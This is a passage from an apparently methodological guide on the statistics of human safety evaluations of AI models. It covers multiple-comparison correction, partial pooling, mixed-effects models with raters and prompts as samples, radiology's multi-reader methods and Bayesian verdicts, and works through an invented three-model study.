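Even with a 5% error rate for each test, many of the significant results can be wrong. Suppose 50 of the 60 comparisons involve no difference, and the other ten involve real differences that each test has a 33% chance of detecting. On average there will be 2.5 false positives and 3.3 true ones, so about 43% of the significant results will be wrong. This percentage is high because few of the differences are real and the tests have low power, and small exploratory studies often have both problems. Running twice as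 many tests with the same mix would not change the percentage, which supports Rubin's view that the number of tests isn't a problem in itself.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, think always using Bonferroni and never correcting both ignore the consequences of errors. In their view, Bonferroni makes sense only if real effects are rare and false positives are so much worse than false negatives that very low power is acceptable. They also think never correcting is unwise, especially in a large exploratory search, where nobody can judge by intuition how many results are due to chance. This seems right, so a safety study may need different correction rules for different results.

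### Partial pooling instead of correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose changing the estimates instead of the thresholds. They use a multilevel model, which treats the true effects in different groups as draws from a common distribution. It pulls the groups' estimates towards their overall average, and pulls harder when the estimates are noisy or the groups are similar. This is called partial pooling. In a simple case with equally precise estimates, it multiplies the z-score of a difference (the difference divided by its standard error) by

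1/√(1 + sampling variance/variance between groups)

If the groups hardly differ, this factor is close to zero and few comparisons are significant. If they differ a lot, it is close to 1 and the analysis changes little.

Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects varied little compared with the noise. Ordinary comparisons found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With partial pooling, those figures were 5% and 89%. Gelman and colleagues care more about the sign than about false positives, because they think two effects are almost never exactly equal. In a safety study, getting the sign wrong would mean calling the more harmful model the safer one.

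With only three models, however, partial pooling offers little protection. In the invented study, the averages for A, B and C have a variance of about 0.055, of which sampling noise accounts for only 0.002. The factor is therefore about 0.98, which is almost no correction. Three averages are also too few to estimate how much models vary in general. A 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.12 to 1.5 points.

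The assumption of a common distribution may also be wrong. If A and C were two versions of the same model and B came from another developer, B would make the estimated variance large. The analysis would then barely pull A and C together, although they are the pair most likely to produce a false positive.

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019) tested situations like this in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* They simulated 201,600 data sets with 5, 10 or 20 groups, in which some pairs of groups were exactly equal and the others differed. Partial pooling did not reliably hold the family-wise error rate at 5%. When pooling was weak or moderate, even slightly unequal group sizes could raise the rate. This matters for human evaluations because raters often drop out or skip items, which can leave groups unequal in size.

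Some researchers also apply the argument to the wrong part of the analysis. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret scientific conclusions, made no correction partly because its analysis included random effects for participants and conclusions. A random effect treats the people or items in a study as a sample from a larger population, which pulls the estimate for each one towards the group's average. But *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) explains that the argument holds only if the quantities being compared themselves come from a common distribution. In a safety study, random effects for raters and prompts do not pool the AI models, so comparisons between the models remain uncorrected. *Generics in science communication* also cites its preregistration, which limits the researchers' freedom to choose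 their analyses but doesn't reduce the number of tests.

Pooling across dimensions of safety would be riskier. In the coaching study, pooling reduced one school's estimated effect from 28 points to 11 because the other schools had smaller effects. If a model gave unusual help with weapons but behaved well on five other dimensions, pooling could make the weapons problem look smaller in the same way. Gelman and colleagues say that pooling suits estimates of the same phenomenon, and that outcomes from very different domains need a more elaborate model. Partial pooling is more useful for 20 similar prompt categories than for three models or six unrelated harms.

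### False alarms and missed harms

Correction reduces false alarms but makes real harms easier to miss. Suppose a new model is more harmful on one dimension, and a single test at 0.05 would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table shows how a Bonferroni correction affects that test, using a large-sample approximation.

| Tests in the family | Threshold | Chance of missing the harm |
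|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.017 | 34% |
| 18 | 0.0028 | 58% |
| 60 | 0.0008 | 71% |

Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. A trial may record hundreds of kinds of side effect. ICH E9, an international guideline on the statistics of drug trials, recommends describing most safety data with summaries and confidence intervals. It allows researchers to use p-values to flag differences that deserve a closer look. The version published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, says that correction is appropriate when researchers test hypotheses about safety, but that false negatives are "usually of more concern". It also advises caution about uncorrected significant results.

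EMEA, the European regulator, more bluntly calls correction "counterproductive" when researchers run many tests to flag possible risks. A large difference in a serious side effect should cause concern whatever its p-value. But if a company wants to claim that its drug is safer, EMEA applies the same control of false positives as it does to measures of whether the drug works. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, explains that regulators want to show the absence of harm, and that failing to prove harm does not show this.

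AI researchers can adopt the distinction between flagging a risk and claiming an advantage. The case for flagging risks without correcting for multiple comparisons may even be stronger in AI, because a developer can often check a suspicious result the same day by running new prompts, while a drug company may need another trial. This difference shrinks when the follow-up needs scarce experts. Drug trials also have outside regulators who examine the flags. An AI developer may be the only one to see them, so it should publish the full list of tests and explain what it did about each flag.

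### Choosing by purpose

When screening for harms, researchers should generally leave the p-values uncorrected and report how many false alarms they expect. With 60 tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, they would expect three. They can then retest each flagged dimension with new prompts and, if possible, new raters. On average, 0.15 of the three false alarms would be significant again at the same level. A real harm with an 80% chance of detection in each test would be detected in both 64% of the time, compared with 29% in a single round with a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests. Retesting takes extra work, but only on the flagged dimensions. If there are too many flags to investigate, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a reasonable way to shorten the list, perhaps with a false discovery rate of 10% or 20%.

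Screening should not depend on p-values alone. The lumbar fusion study also flagged any answer that at least one surgeon scored 1 or 2 for accuracy or patient safety. This rule flagged two of Gemini's 30 answers, one about showering and one about discharge from the wound. The other two surgeons scored both answers higher, so the averages hid the problem. The same two questions had the lowest average safety scores for all three chatbots, which suggests a shared weakness in wound advice that a test for differences between chatbots could not have found. The prompts explicitly asked for warning signs, so the study doesn't show how often the chatbots would leave them out when a patient simply asks when they can shower.

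To rank models, researchers should use Holm's procedure across all the pairs in the ranking. With one overall score, five models require ten tests. If researchers only want to compare a new model with four older ones, they need four tests. They don't need a significant overall test first, because Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate on its own. They should also report the raw p-values, so that readers who define the family differently can make their own correction.

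For a single release decision, the best remedy is to reduce the number of tests that need correction. ICH E9 suggests naming one primary outcome, one critical comparison or one summary measure in advance. A developer could choose the difference in average harm score between the new model and the current one, and test it once at 0.05. Other outcomes can then be exploratory. Hong and colleagues, for example, did not correct for multiple comparisons among the secondary outcomes in their laboratory trial.

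A developer that wants to make further claims can use fixed-sequence testing. The developer lists the comparisons in order of importance before seeing the scores, tests each at the full 0.05, and stops at the first that isn't significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, because the first comparison with no real difference has only a 5% chance of being significant, and if it isn't, testing stops before any false positive can occur.

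The order of the comparisons matters. Suppose the developer of B plans to compare B with A first, then B with C, and finally A with C. The p-values are 0.013, 0.0008 and 0.099, so the developer can claim both differences involving B. If the plan had started with A and C, testing would have stopped after that first comparison, and the developer could not have claimed either difference. A developer that chooses the order after seeing the scores loses the protection entirely.

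If a claim requires success on every outcome, each test can use a significance threshold of 0.05, but power falls quickly as outcomes are added. With six independent outcomes and 80% power for each, the chance that all six are significant is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A developer that wants to claim an improvement on every dimension therefore needs a much larger study than a developer that has chosen a single primary outcome.

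These rules limit only the favourable claims a developer can make. If the new model looks more harmful on an outcome that comes after the stopping point, the developer should still report and investigate that result. EMEA makes the same exception for drugs. It treats a safety result in the wrong direction as a possible warning, even when the trial's plan gave that outcome a different role.

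## Treating raters and prompts as samples: mixed-effects models

Most of the tests so far have treated only the raters or only the prompts as a sample. The one standard error that accounted for both was an approximation. A mixed-effects model accounts for both in a single analysis. It splits each score into parts due to the AI model, the rater and the prompt, and estimates how much each part varies.

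### The parts of a score

For one rater's score of one model's answer to one prompt, the model is:

score = model effect + rater effect + prompt effect + rater-by-model effect + prompt-by-model effect + error

| Term | Meaning | Affects the gap between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Model effect | The AI model's average score over all raters and prompts | Yes, this is what the study is about |
| Rater effect | How severe this rater is with every AI model | No |
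| Prompt effect | How harmful the answers to this prompt are, whichever AI model wrote them | No |
| Rater-by-model effect | How much more severe this rater is with this AI model than with the others | Yes |
| Prompt-by-model effect | How much worse this AI model does on this prompt than its average suggests | Yes |
| Error | Everything else | Yes |

Rater 4's average harm scores in the invented study can be split into three parts. Models A and B average 2.40 and 2.10 across all raters. Rater 4 scores the two models 0.50 higher overall than the average rater does, which is the rater effect. Rater 4 also scores B 0.5 points lower than A, while the average rater scores it 0.3 lower, so the rater-by-model effect adds 0.1 to A's score and subtracts 0.1 from B's. Rater 4's averages are therefore 2.40 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 3.0 for A and 2.10 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 2.5 for B.

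Judd and colleagues also include a term for a rater's reaction to a particular prompt, which is the same whichever model answers it. Someone who dislikes any discussion of drug doses might score both models' answers to a dosing question high. This reaction cancels when the analysis uses the difference between the two scores. A rater's reaction to a single answer doesn't cancel, and a study can separate it from the error only if raters score the same answers more than once.

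### What "fixed" and "random" mean

A fixed effect is a separate quantity for each level of a factor. The AI models are fixed effects because the developer wants to compare A and B specifically, not treat them as a sample of possible models. For a random effect, the analysis estimates the variance of the population that the levels came from, usually assuming a normal distribution. Raters are a random effect because another run of the study would have different people in it.

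Treating raters as fixed limits the claim to those raters. This is sometimes what the developer wants, for example if the same three chemists will review every future model. Treating them as random supports a broader claim but requires more assumptions. One is that there is no known reason to expect any particular rater to score higher or lower than the others. If two of five raters are chemists and three are lawyers, profession belongs in the model as a fixed effect. The broader claim also extends only to people who would have been recruited in the same way. Five employees of the developer may represent its other employees, but they don't represent the public, whatever statistical model is used.

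Psychologists have argued about this for 50 years, mostly about test materials, because they already treated participants as a sample. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, trace the argument to a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. Researchers were testing whether people read one type of word faster than another, using perhaps 20 words of each type, and then generalising to the whole language. Clark pointed out that words have idiosyncrasies, as people do, so a result could be due to the particular words chosen.

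Clark's remedy, min F′, combines a test that treats participants as the sample (F1) with one that treats items as the sample (F2):

min F′ = F1 × F2/(F1 + F2)

With two conditions, each F is the square of the corresponding t statistic. In the original invented study, F is 18 for raters and 3.6 for prompts, so min F′ is 3.0. Its square root, 1.73, equals the gap of 0.30 divided by 0.173, the standard error from the earlier approximation, because the two methods are the same calculation.

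Many researchers found min F′ too strict and instead required the separate tests on participants and items to both be significant. In principle this is a mistake, because unusual items can make the test on participants significant, and unusual participants can make the test on items significant. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that either test alone could produce ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also confirmed that min F′ is very conservative when items or participants vary little. Even so, when Barr and colleagues simulated a design in which every item appeared in both conditions, requiring both tests to be significant gave 6–7% false positives, against 14–18% for the test on participants alone and about 3% for min F′.

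Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended Clark's argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Participants in that field often respond to photographs of people chosen to represent an ethnic group, and researchers had seldom accounted for how the choice of photographs might affect their results. The paper recommends mixed-effects models, which ordinary software could fit by then. A safety study that uses 40 prompts to represent "harmful requests" has the same problem.

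### Three standard errors for one gap

Suppose the developer now runs the follow-up study planned earlier, in which five raters score A and B on 40 prompts of a single type. Each rater happens to favour B by the same margin as before, so the average gap is again 0.30. The three variances also turn out as planned, at 0.015 for rater-by-model, 0.2 for prompt-by-model and 0.4 for the residual. In R, a statistical programming language, the lme4 package fits the model to the 200 differences with one line:

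`lmer(difference ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | prompt))`

The table compares this with analyses that treat fewer things as samples.

| Treated as a sample | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 200 differences | 0.055 | 199 | 0.19 to 0.41 | below 0.000001 |
| Raters | 0.071 | 4 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.013 |
| Prompts | 0.084 | 39 | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.001 |
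| Raters and prompts | 0.100 | about 13 | 0.08 to 0.52 | 0.010 |

The last standard error combines the two above it. Their squares, 0.005 and 0.007, both include the same residual noise term, 0.4/200 = 0.002, so we add the squares and subtract that term once. This gives 0.010, whose square root is 0.100.

Degrees of freedom measure how much independent information lies behind a standard error. When there are few of them, the standard error is itself unreliable, and the interval has to be wider to compensate. With one sample of n units there are n − 1. For a sum of several parts, Satterthwaite's method gives an approximate number:

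(total)²/(sum of each part squared, divided by its own degrees of freedom)

Here that is 0.010²/(0.005²/4 + 0.007²/39 + 0.002²/156), or about 13. The third part has 4 × 39 = 156 degrees of freedom. The raters' part makes up most of the denominator because it comes from only five people.

These corrections matter most for the smallest panels. An analysis that treats only raters as a sample but uses the normal distribution's cut-off of 1.96 would have a false-positive rate of 12% with five raters and 19% with three. Kenward and Roger's method, the main alternative to Satterthwaite's, can also increase the standard error itself to allow for uncertainty in the estimated variances. Either method is acceptable for a small study, but large-sample p-values are not.

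In the table, the p-value for raters and prompts together is slightly lower than the one for raters alone, even though the claim is broader. This is because the test on raters alone has so few degrees of freedom that it needs a very large t statistic to produce a small p-value. The intervals are in the expected order, with the widest for the broadest claim, which is a good reason to report them.

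The follow-up supports the claim that raters like these would find B safer on prompts of this type. It doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter, because the interval starts at 0.08 and the developer had decided that a gap below 0.2 would not affect the release. Treating all 200 differences as independent would have raised the lower limit to 0.19 and made the question look almost settled.

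For the original study, whose standard error was 0.165, the same model gives a p-value of 0.08 and an interval from −0.04 to 0.64.

### The ordinal version

For scores on an ordinal scale, the same terms can predict the odds of each score or a higher one:

log(odds of scoring c or higher) = model effect + rater effect + prompt effect + rater-by-model effect + prompt-by-model effect − threshold for c

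The thresholds allow for uneven steps between scores. If A's effect is 0.5 higher than B's, A's odds of reaching any given score are e^0.5, or 1.65, times B's for the same rater and a comparable prompt. If B had a 10% chance of getting a 4 or 5, A would have a chance of about 15%.

Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, use this model to compare three language models on 25 programming tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and each attempt was scored as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Claude 4 Sonnet's odds of a better score were 1.73 times those of GPT 4.1 (95% interval 0.92 to 3.26), but the three models did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.27).

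Kuhn and Couch include an effect for each task but no task-by-model effect, and call this a minimalist approach. It assumes that a task that is hard for one model is equally hard for the others. If they had found a significant difference between models, the omission would have been a reason to doubt that result, since some models may simply have suited these 25 tasks.

The ordinal model also assumes that the same odds ratio applies at every threshold. The scores of the invented models D and E from earlier violate this badly. D's odds of scoring 2 or more are 0.8 times E's, but its odds of scoring 3 or more are 17 times E's. A single odds ratio would hide the difference that matters most for safety.

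The R function that Kuhn and Couch use for the ordinal model gives large-sample p-values, with no equivalent of Satterthwaite's correction, so the p-values will tend to be too low in a study with as few as five raters. A linear model is therefore a sensible main analysis for a small panel, with the ordinal model as a check on whether the scale affects the conclusion.

### Prompts as a sample in NIST's benchmark analysis

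Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to automated benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, the US standards agency. They propose treating the questions as a sample and using generalized linear mixed models, which extend mixed-effects models to outcomes such as right or wrong answers. They tested the method on simulated data and on 22 language models' answers to three benchmarks.

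The mixed models' estimates of accuracy on similar questions in general were close to the simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. According to NIST's summary, this extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which researchers can check against the data. A benchmark with hundreds of questions has enough data for a reasonable check, but five raters are too few, so researchers shouldn't expect the same gain from a small human evaluation.

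The way the analysis divides up the variance is more useful for human evaluation. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple data tables and one about formal logic. On the table questions, their accuracy varied more from question to question, but they were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly. Researchers can see this difference only if each model answers every question several times.

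The invented study collected one answer per prompt from each model, so its prompt-by-model variance combines a model's lasting weaknesses on certain prompts with chance variation in its answers. If much of the variance comes from chance, generating several answers to each prompt would lower the standard error without any new prompts.

### Ignoring who gave which rating

NIST's analysis has no human raters. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring which rater gave each rating. They used the bootstrap, which simulates new studies by drawing repeatedly from existing data. Unlike their earlier simulations, it doesn't assume a particular distribution. One of their three data sets was DICES, in which every rater rated every conversation.

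As in the earlier simulations, model A matched the human ratings and model B was a distorted copy, here with 30% of its ratings randomly altered. Pandita and colleagues ran the comparison in two ways. They kept rater identity by drawing one panel of raters and using it for all conversations, and ignored it by drawing new raters for each conversation.

With 5,000 ratings (40 for each of 125 conversations), the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation kept rater identity and 0.019 when it ignored identity. With only 20% of B's ratings altered, the difference was significant at 25,000 ratings when the simulation ignored identity, but was not significant even at 50,000 when it kept identity.

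The second data set contained social media comments in batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch. Accuracy needed 500 ratings to reach significance when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept them. The third data set, on offensive language across 21 countries, was simulated only without rater identity, so it doesn't add to the comparison.

The direction of these results is convincing, but their size doesn't transfer directly to a small crossed study. The simulations draw raters separately for A and B, so differences between the two panels don't cancel as they do when the same five people score both models. But 40 raters per conversation average out individual quirks far better than five do. In the follow-up study, grouping the scores by prompt but ignoring which rater gave them would reduce the p-value from 0.010 to 0.001.

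### A rater variance of 0.0014

Including raters in a mixed-effects model doesn't help if the rater term is the wrong one. Song, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*, asked GPT 3.5, GPT 4.0 and Llama 3.1 to write code for 207 statistical tasks. Nine raters scored the results without knowing which model had produced them. Three scored the quality of the code, three whether it ran and three the quality of its output, for a total of 18,630 scores on ten criteria. Song and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects model with a random effect for the rater. The rater variance was 0.0014 and the residual variance was 2.8027, so they concluded that "rater variability is minimal" and that the raters were highly consistent.

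The first conclusion is right if it is about average severity. A variance of 0.0014 is a standard deviation of 0.04 points, so no rater was much harsher than the others in the same group. But this is little evidence of whether the raters agreed, because raters with the same average can disagree about every item.

The residual variance is also an unfair comparison, because the model has no term for the task. The residual therefore includes the large difference between code that ran and code that failed, and almost any difference between raters would look small beside that. Some of the agreement also came from the procedure, since code that ran without errors automatically got full marks for running, and quality controllers resolved inconsistencies in the scores before the analysis.

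The mixed-effects model has no rater-by-model term, so it cannot show whether some raters favour one of the language models, which is the main concern when comparing them. Differences in raters' average severity are the only kind of rater variation that cancels out in the comparison.

The missing terms also affected the main result. GPT 4.0 scored 0.0607 points per criterion above GPT 3.5, a difference that is significant in the mixed-effects model, with a standard error of 0.030. Over ten criteria, this adds up to a gap of 0.607 in the total score. But in the paper's analysis of total scores, that gap has a 95% interval from −1.59 to 2.73, which is far from significant. The mixed-effects model treats the 6,210 scores for each language model as almost independent, although they come from 207 tasks.

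The analysis of total scores errs in the other direction, because it does not account for all three language models attempting the same tasks. A mixed-effects model with task, task-by-model and rater-by-model terms would have avoided both mistakes. Song and colleagues had more than enough data to estimate the task terms, but only three raters per criterion to estimate the rater-by-model term.

### Can three to five raters count as a sample?

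The main objection to treating a few raters as random is that so few people give a poor estimate of the population's variance. The five raters' margins for B have a standard deviation of 0.158. Even if the margins are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation runs from 0.09 to 0.45. With three raters and the same sample standard deviation, it would run from 0.08 to 0.99.

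The estimate can also be zero when the true variance is not. In the follow-up study, the five margins have a variance of 0.025. Residual noise alone would produce a variance of 0.4/40 = 0.010, so the estimate of the rater-by-model variance is the remaining 0.015. If another five raters agreed so closely that their margins had a variance below 0.010, the software would report zero, because a variance can't be negative. If the true values are those of the follow-up study, this will happen to about 19% of panels of five and 33% of panels of three.

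A result like this is called a singular fit. In the follow-up study, setting the rater-by-model variance to zero would reduce the standard error from 0.100 to about 0.084 and raise the degrees of freedom from 13 to about 39. The analysis would then treat the raters as fixed, even though the paper's conclusions were still meant to generalise to new ones.

Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, studied the problem by simulating how temperature affects plant height on two to eight mountains. The mountains correspond to raters and the temperature effect to the gap between two AI models. When the true average effect was zero but the effect varied between mountains, singular fits gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 1–3% for other fits of the same model. Omitting the mountains from the analysis gave a false positive rate of 20% when the effect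 varied a little and 80% when it varied a lot.

Oberpriller and colleagues conclude that how the analyst handles a singular fit matters more than the number of groups. They recommend starting with a random effect, however few groups there are, and switching to fixed effects only if the fit is singular. They also suggest designing studies with at least eight groups. The usual minimums range from five in ecology to 30 or 50 in sociology, but Oberpriller and colleagues know of no systematic study that supports any of them. Gomes (2022) also found that having few groups makes the variance between groups hard to estimate but does little harm to the estimate of the main effect or its uncertainty.

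The usual fixed-effects analysis estimates the gap for these five raters only, and its standard error leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of raters. Oberpriller and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate effect for each mountain and then using the bootstrap to get a standard error for the overall average. A researcher who only moves "rater" from the random to the fixed part of the model can support only a narrower claim and should say so.

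If the claim is about people like these raters, it is better to treat even three raters as a sample and accept the wide interval. Three raters with an average margin of 0.30 and the same standard deviation of 0.158 would give an interval from −0.09 to 0.69, before allowing for the choice of prompts. That would be frustrating if all three had preferred B, but the only way to narrow the interval would be to change the question.

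### How many random effects to include

Researchers also disagree about which random effects to include. A rater effect is usually called a random intercept, and a rater-by-model effect is called a random slope. A "maximal" model includes every random intercept and slope that can be estimated with the study's design, and the correlations between them.

Barr and colleagues argue for maximal models in any study that tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. They simulated experiments with 24 participants and 12 or 24 items. When every item appeared in both conditions and there was no true effect, models with only random intercepts gave false positives in 44–50% of experiments under the usual tests, compared with 6–7% for maximal models. Of 20 articles in one journal that used mixed-effects models, six used only random intercepts and another six didn't say which random effects they used.

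Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, reply that maximal models often have more parameters than the data can support. They reanalysed an experiment with 56 participants, 32 items and three two-level factors, for which the maximal model has 72 variances and correlations. The software produced plausible-looking estimates, but a check of the fitted model showed that much of this structure was redundant. They removed the correlations, dropped the variances that didn't significantly improve the fit and tested whether any correlations should be restored. Three variances and one correlation remained. In this and their other reanalyses, the conclusions about the experimental effects were the same as with the maximal model. They also criticise Barr and colleagues' simulations for using unrealistically large effects and correlations.

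Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, add that the extra terms can reduce power considerably. In simulations with 50 participants and 20 items, they found that selecting the terms from the data gave more power without more false positives. They used a lenient threshold of 0.2 for keeping a term, because the usual 0.05 tends to remove terms that belong in the model. Oberpriller and colleagues side with Barr's group, preferring slightly conservative results because some analysts try several analyses and report the significant ones.

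When a study compares two AI models, much of this dispute disappears, because the model for differences has only three variances. Of these, the rater-by-model variance is the most likely to look unnecessary in a small study. If the true variances are those of the follow-up study, a test with five raters would fail to detect it about 58% of the time at the 0.05 level, and about a third of the time even at the 0.2 level. Researchers who used such a test to decide whether to keep the term would therefore often drop it, even though it represents disagreement between raters about which model is safer. For small panels, Barr and colleagues are right that the study's design should determine whether the term is included.

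Bates and colleagues' warning becomes more important with more AI models. For k models, a maximal structure has k(k + 1)/2 variances and correlations for raters and the same number for prompts. With five models, that means 15 for raters alone, and five raters can't provide enough data to estimate them. A reasonable compromise is a single rater-by-model variance shared by all the AI models. Alternatively, the researcher can analyse the differences for each pair of models separately and apply Holm's correction.

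### Methods from radiology

Radiologists use very similar studies to compare scanning techniques. A few doctors, called readers, interpret scans of the same patients made with each technique, and the researchers want a result that holds for other readers and other patients. The methods for analyzing these studies are called multi-reader multi-case analysis. Readers correspond to raters, patients to prompts, and scanning techniques to AI models.

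Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published a widely used version in 1995. It starts with one summary figure for each reader with each technique. In radiology this figure usually measures how well the reader separates diseased patients from healthy ones, but it could also be an average harm score or the share of answers scoring 4 or 5. The variance of the gap between techniques has two parts. One comes directly from the spread of the readers' gaps, and the other is the extra uncertainty from the choice of cases, which the researcher can estimate by repeatedly resampling the cases.

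In the follow-up study, the two parts of the variance are 0.005 each and sum to 0.010, so the standard error is again 0.100. The method's usual formula for degrees of freedom, from later work by Stephen Hillis, gives 0.010²/(0.005²/4) = 16. The resulting interval is 0.09 to 0.51, nearly the same as before.

The method has an advantage for small panels because it doesn't subtract noise from the spread between readers. If the estimate for cases is negative, the analysis sets it to zero but keeps the readers' part. The standard error therefore can't fall below that of an ordinary t-test on the readers, whereas the standard error from a mixed-effects model with a singular fit can. AI safety researchers with three to eight raters could adopt this method with little change, especially if they care more about the rate of severe failures than the average score.

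However, this method can't make up for a biased or unusually like-minded panel. If three readers happen to agree closely, it too will underestimate the variance between readers.

### Choosing a model and recognising a failed fit

The choice should follow from the claim, and researchers should make it before they see the scores:

1. If the claim is only about these raters, treat raters as fixed and prompts as random. State this limit wherever the result appears.
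2. If the claim is about people like these, treat raters as random and include the rater-by-model term, whether or not it is significant.
3. If the claim is about prompts like these, include the prompt-by-model term as well.
4. Use Satterthwaite's or Kenward and Roger's degrees of freedom.
5. With fewer than five raters, also print each rater's gap between the models, because the estimated variance is too uncertain to summarise them.

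If the fit is singular, the researcher should first remove any correlations between random effects. If the rater-by-model variance is still zero, a cautious alternative is to add the squares of the standard errors for raters alone and for prompts alone, without subtracting the shared noise. For the follow-up study this would give 0.110 instead of 0.100, a small increase that avoids assuming raters never disagree about the models. Another option is to put a prior on the rater variance, as a Bayesian analysis does.

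Some failures trigger a software warning, such as a singular fit or a failure to converge, meaning that the software did not find a stable solution. An estimated variance of exactly zero or a correlation of 1 or −1 indicates a similar problem. Bates and colleagues' example shows that a model can also be too complex without any of these signs. To address this, they use a principal components analysis of the random effects to count how many separate kinds of variation the data support.

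Software usually gives no warning when a model leaves out a necessary term. One sign of a missing term is degrees of freedom in the hundreds or thousands in a study with five raters. Another check can be done in a spreadsheet: the standard error for raters and prompts together should be at least as large as the standard error for either alone. In the follow-up study, these are 0.071 for raters and 0.084 for prompts, so a mixed-effects model that reported 0.06 would be missing a term.

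## Comparing models with Bayesian methods

In the follow-up study, five raters scored model B as 0.30 points safer than model A, with a standard error of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.010. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that B is safer and the probability that it is safer by enough to matter, which the p-value does not. But the researcher has to state how plausible different gaps were before the study, and with five raters those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

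### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior is a probability distribution over the possible true gaps before the data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible gap. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled to sum to 1, and it describes how plausible each gap is after the study.

The arithmetic is simple if the prior and the likelihood are both normal and the prior is centred on zero:

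weight on the data = prior variance/(prior variance + standard error²)

posterior mean = weight × estimate

posterior standard deviation = standard error × √weight

If the researcher chooses a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weight is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. The posterior mean is then 0.24 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.089. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.06 to 0.42, which means the true gap lies in that range with 95% probability, given the data and the prior.

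Now suppose the developer regards any gap of 0.1 or less as no difference in practice, though it would still take a gap of 0.2 to change its choice of release. The table gives the probability that the gap exceeds each threshold under three priors.

| Prior | Safer by over 0.1, before the study | Safer by over 0.1, after it | Safer by over 0.2, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Not defined | 0.98 | 0.84 |
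| Standard deviation 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The flat prior treats all gaps as equally plausible, so on a five-point scale it assumes, before seeing the data, that a gap of 3 points is as likely as one of 0.3. The narrowest prior would suit a developer whose past updates typically moved the harm score by about 0.1. Both priors are defensible, and they give quite different answers.

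The prior matters less as the estimate becomes more precise. In the next table, the estimate stays at 0.30 and only the standard error changes. Each entry is the probability that B is safer by more than 0.1.

| Study | Standard error | Flat prior | Prior SD 0.2 | Prior SD 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.165 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Follow-up | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| A larger study | 0.05 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.999 |

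These figures treat the standard error as known, but it is estimated from only five raters. Allowing for its roughly 13 degrees of freedom lowers the flat-prior figure for the follow-up from 0.98 to 0.97.

A prior centred on zero, usually called sceptical, is cautious about claims of improvement but can make harm harder to detect. If B had scored 0.30 points *worse*, the probability of a harmful change of more than 0.1 would have been only 0.76 under the same narrow prior, and a developer that acts at 0.95 would have done nothing. A test for harm needs a wider prior or a lower threshold for action.

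### Three verdicts instead of two

Demšar later co-wrote *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), the main proposal to replace significance tests in machine learning. The paper argues that two algorithms are never exactly equal, so with enough data a significance test rejects a hypothesis of equality that everybody already knew to be false. One of its examples compares two classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, on a medical data set. The p-value falls from 0.077 with 15 of the 100 test results to 0.048 with all 100, although practically all of the differences in accuracy are below one percentage point.

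Their alternative starts with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences chosen in advance as too small to matter. They use one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. The posterior then gives the probabilities that the first algorithm is practically better, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent. If one of these probabilities exceeds 0.95, they accept the corresponding conclusion. Otherwise the comparison is undecided.

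The 0.95 threshold can be derived from the losses assigned to a wrong verdict and to no verdict. Suppose these are 20 and 1. Announcing a verdict that has probability p of being right then has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p), which is less than the loss from no verdict only if p is above 0.95. If a wrong verdict about safety has a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 0.99. With a region of ±0.1 and the flat prior, the follow-up study's verdict is "B is safer" at a threshold of 0.95 and "undecided" at 0.99. Under either of the other priors, the verdict is "undecided" even at 0.95, though with the wider one the probability falls short by only 0.01.

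Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 data sets, which made 540 comparisons:

| Significance test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

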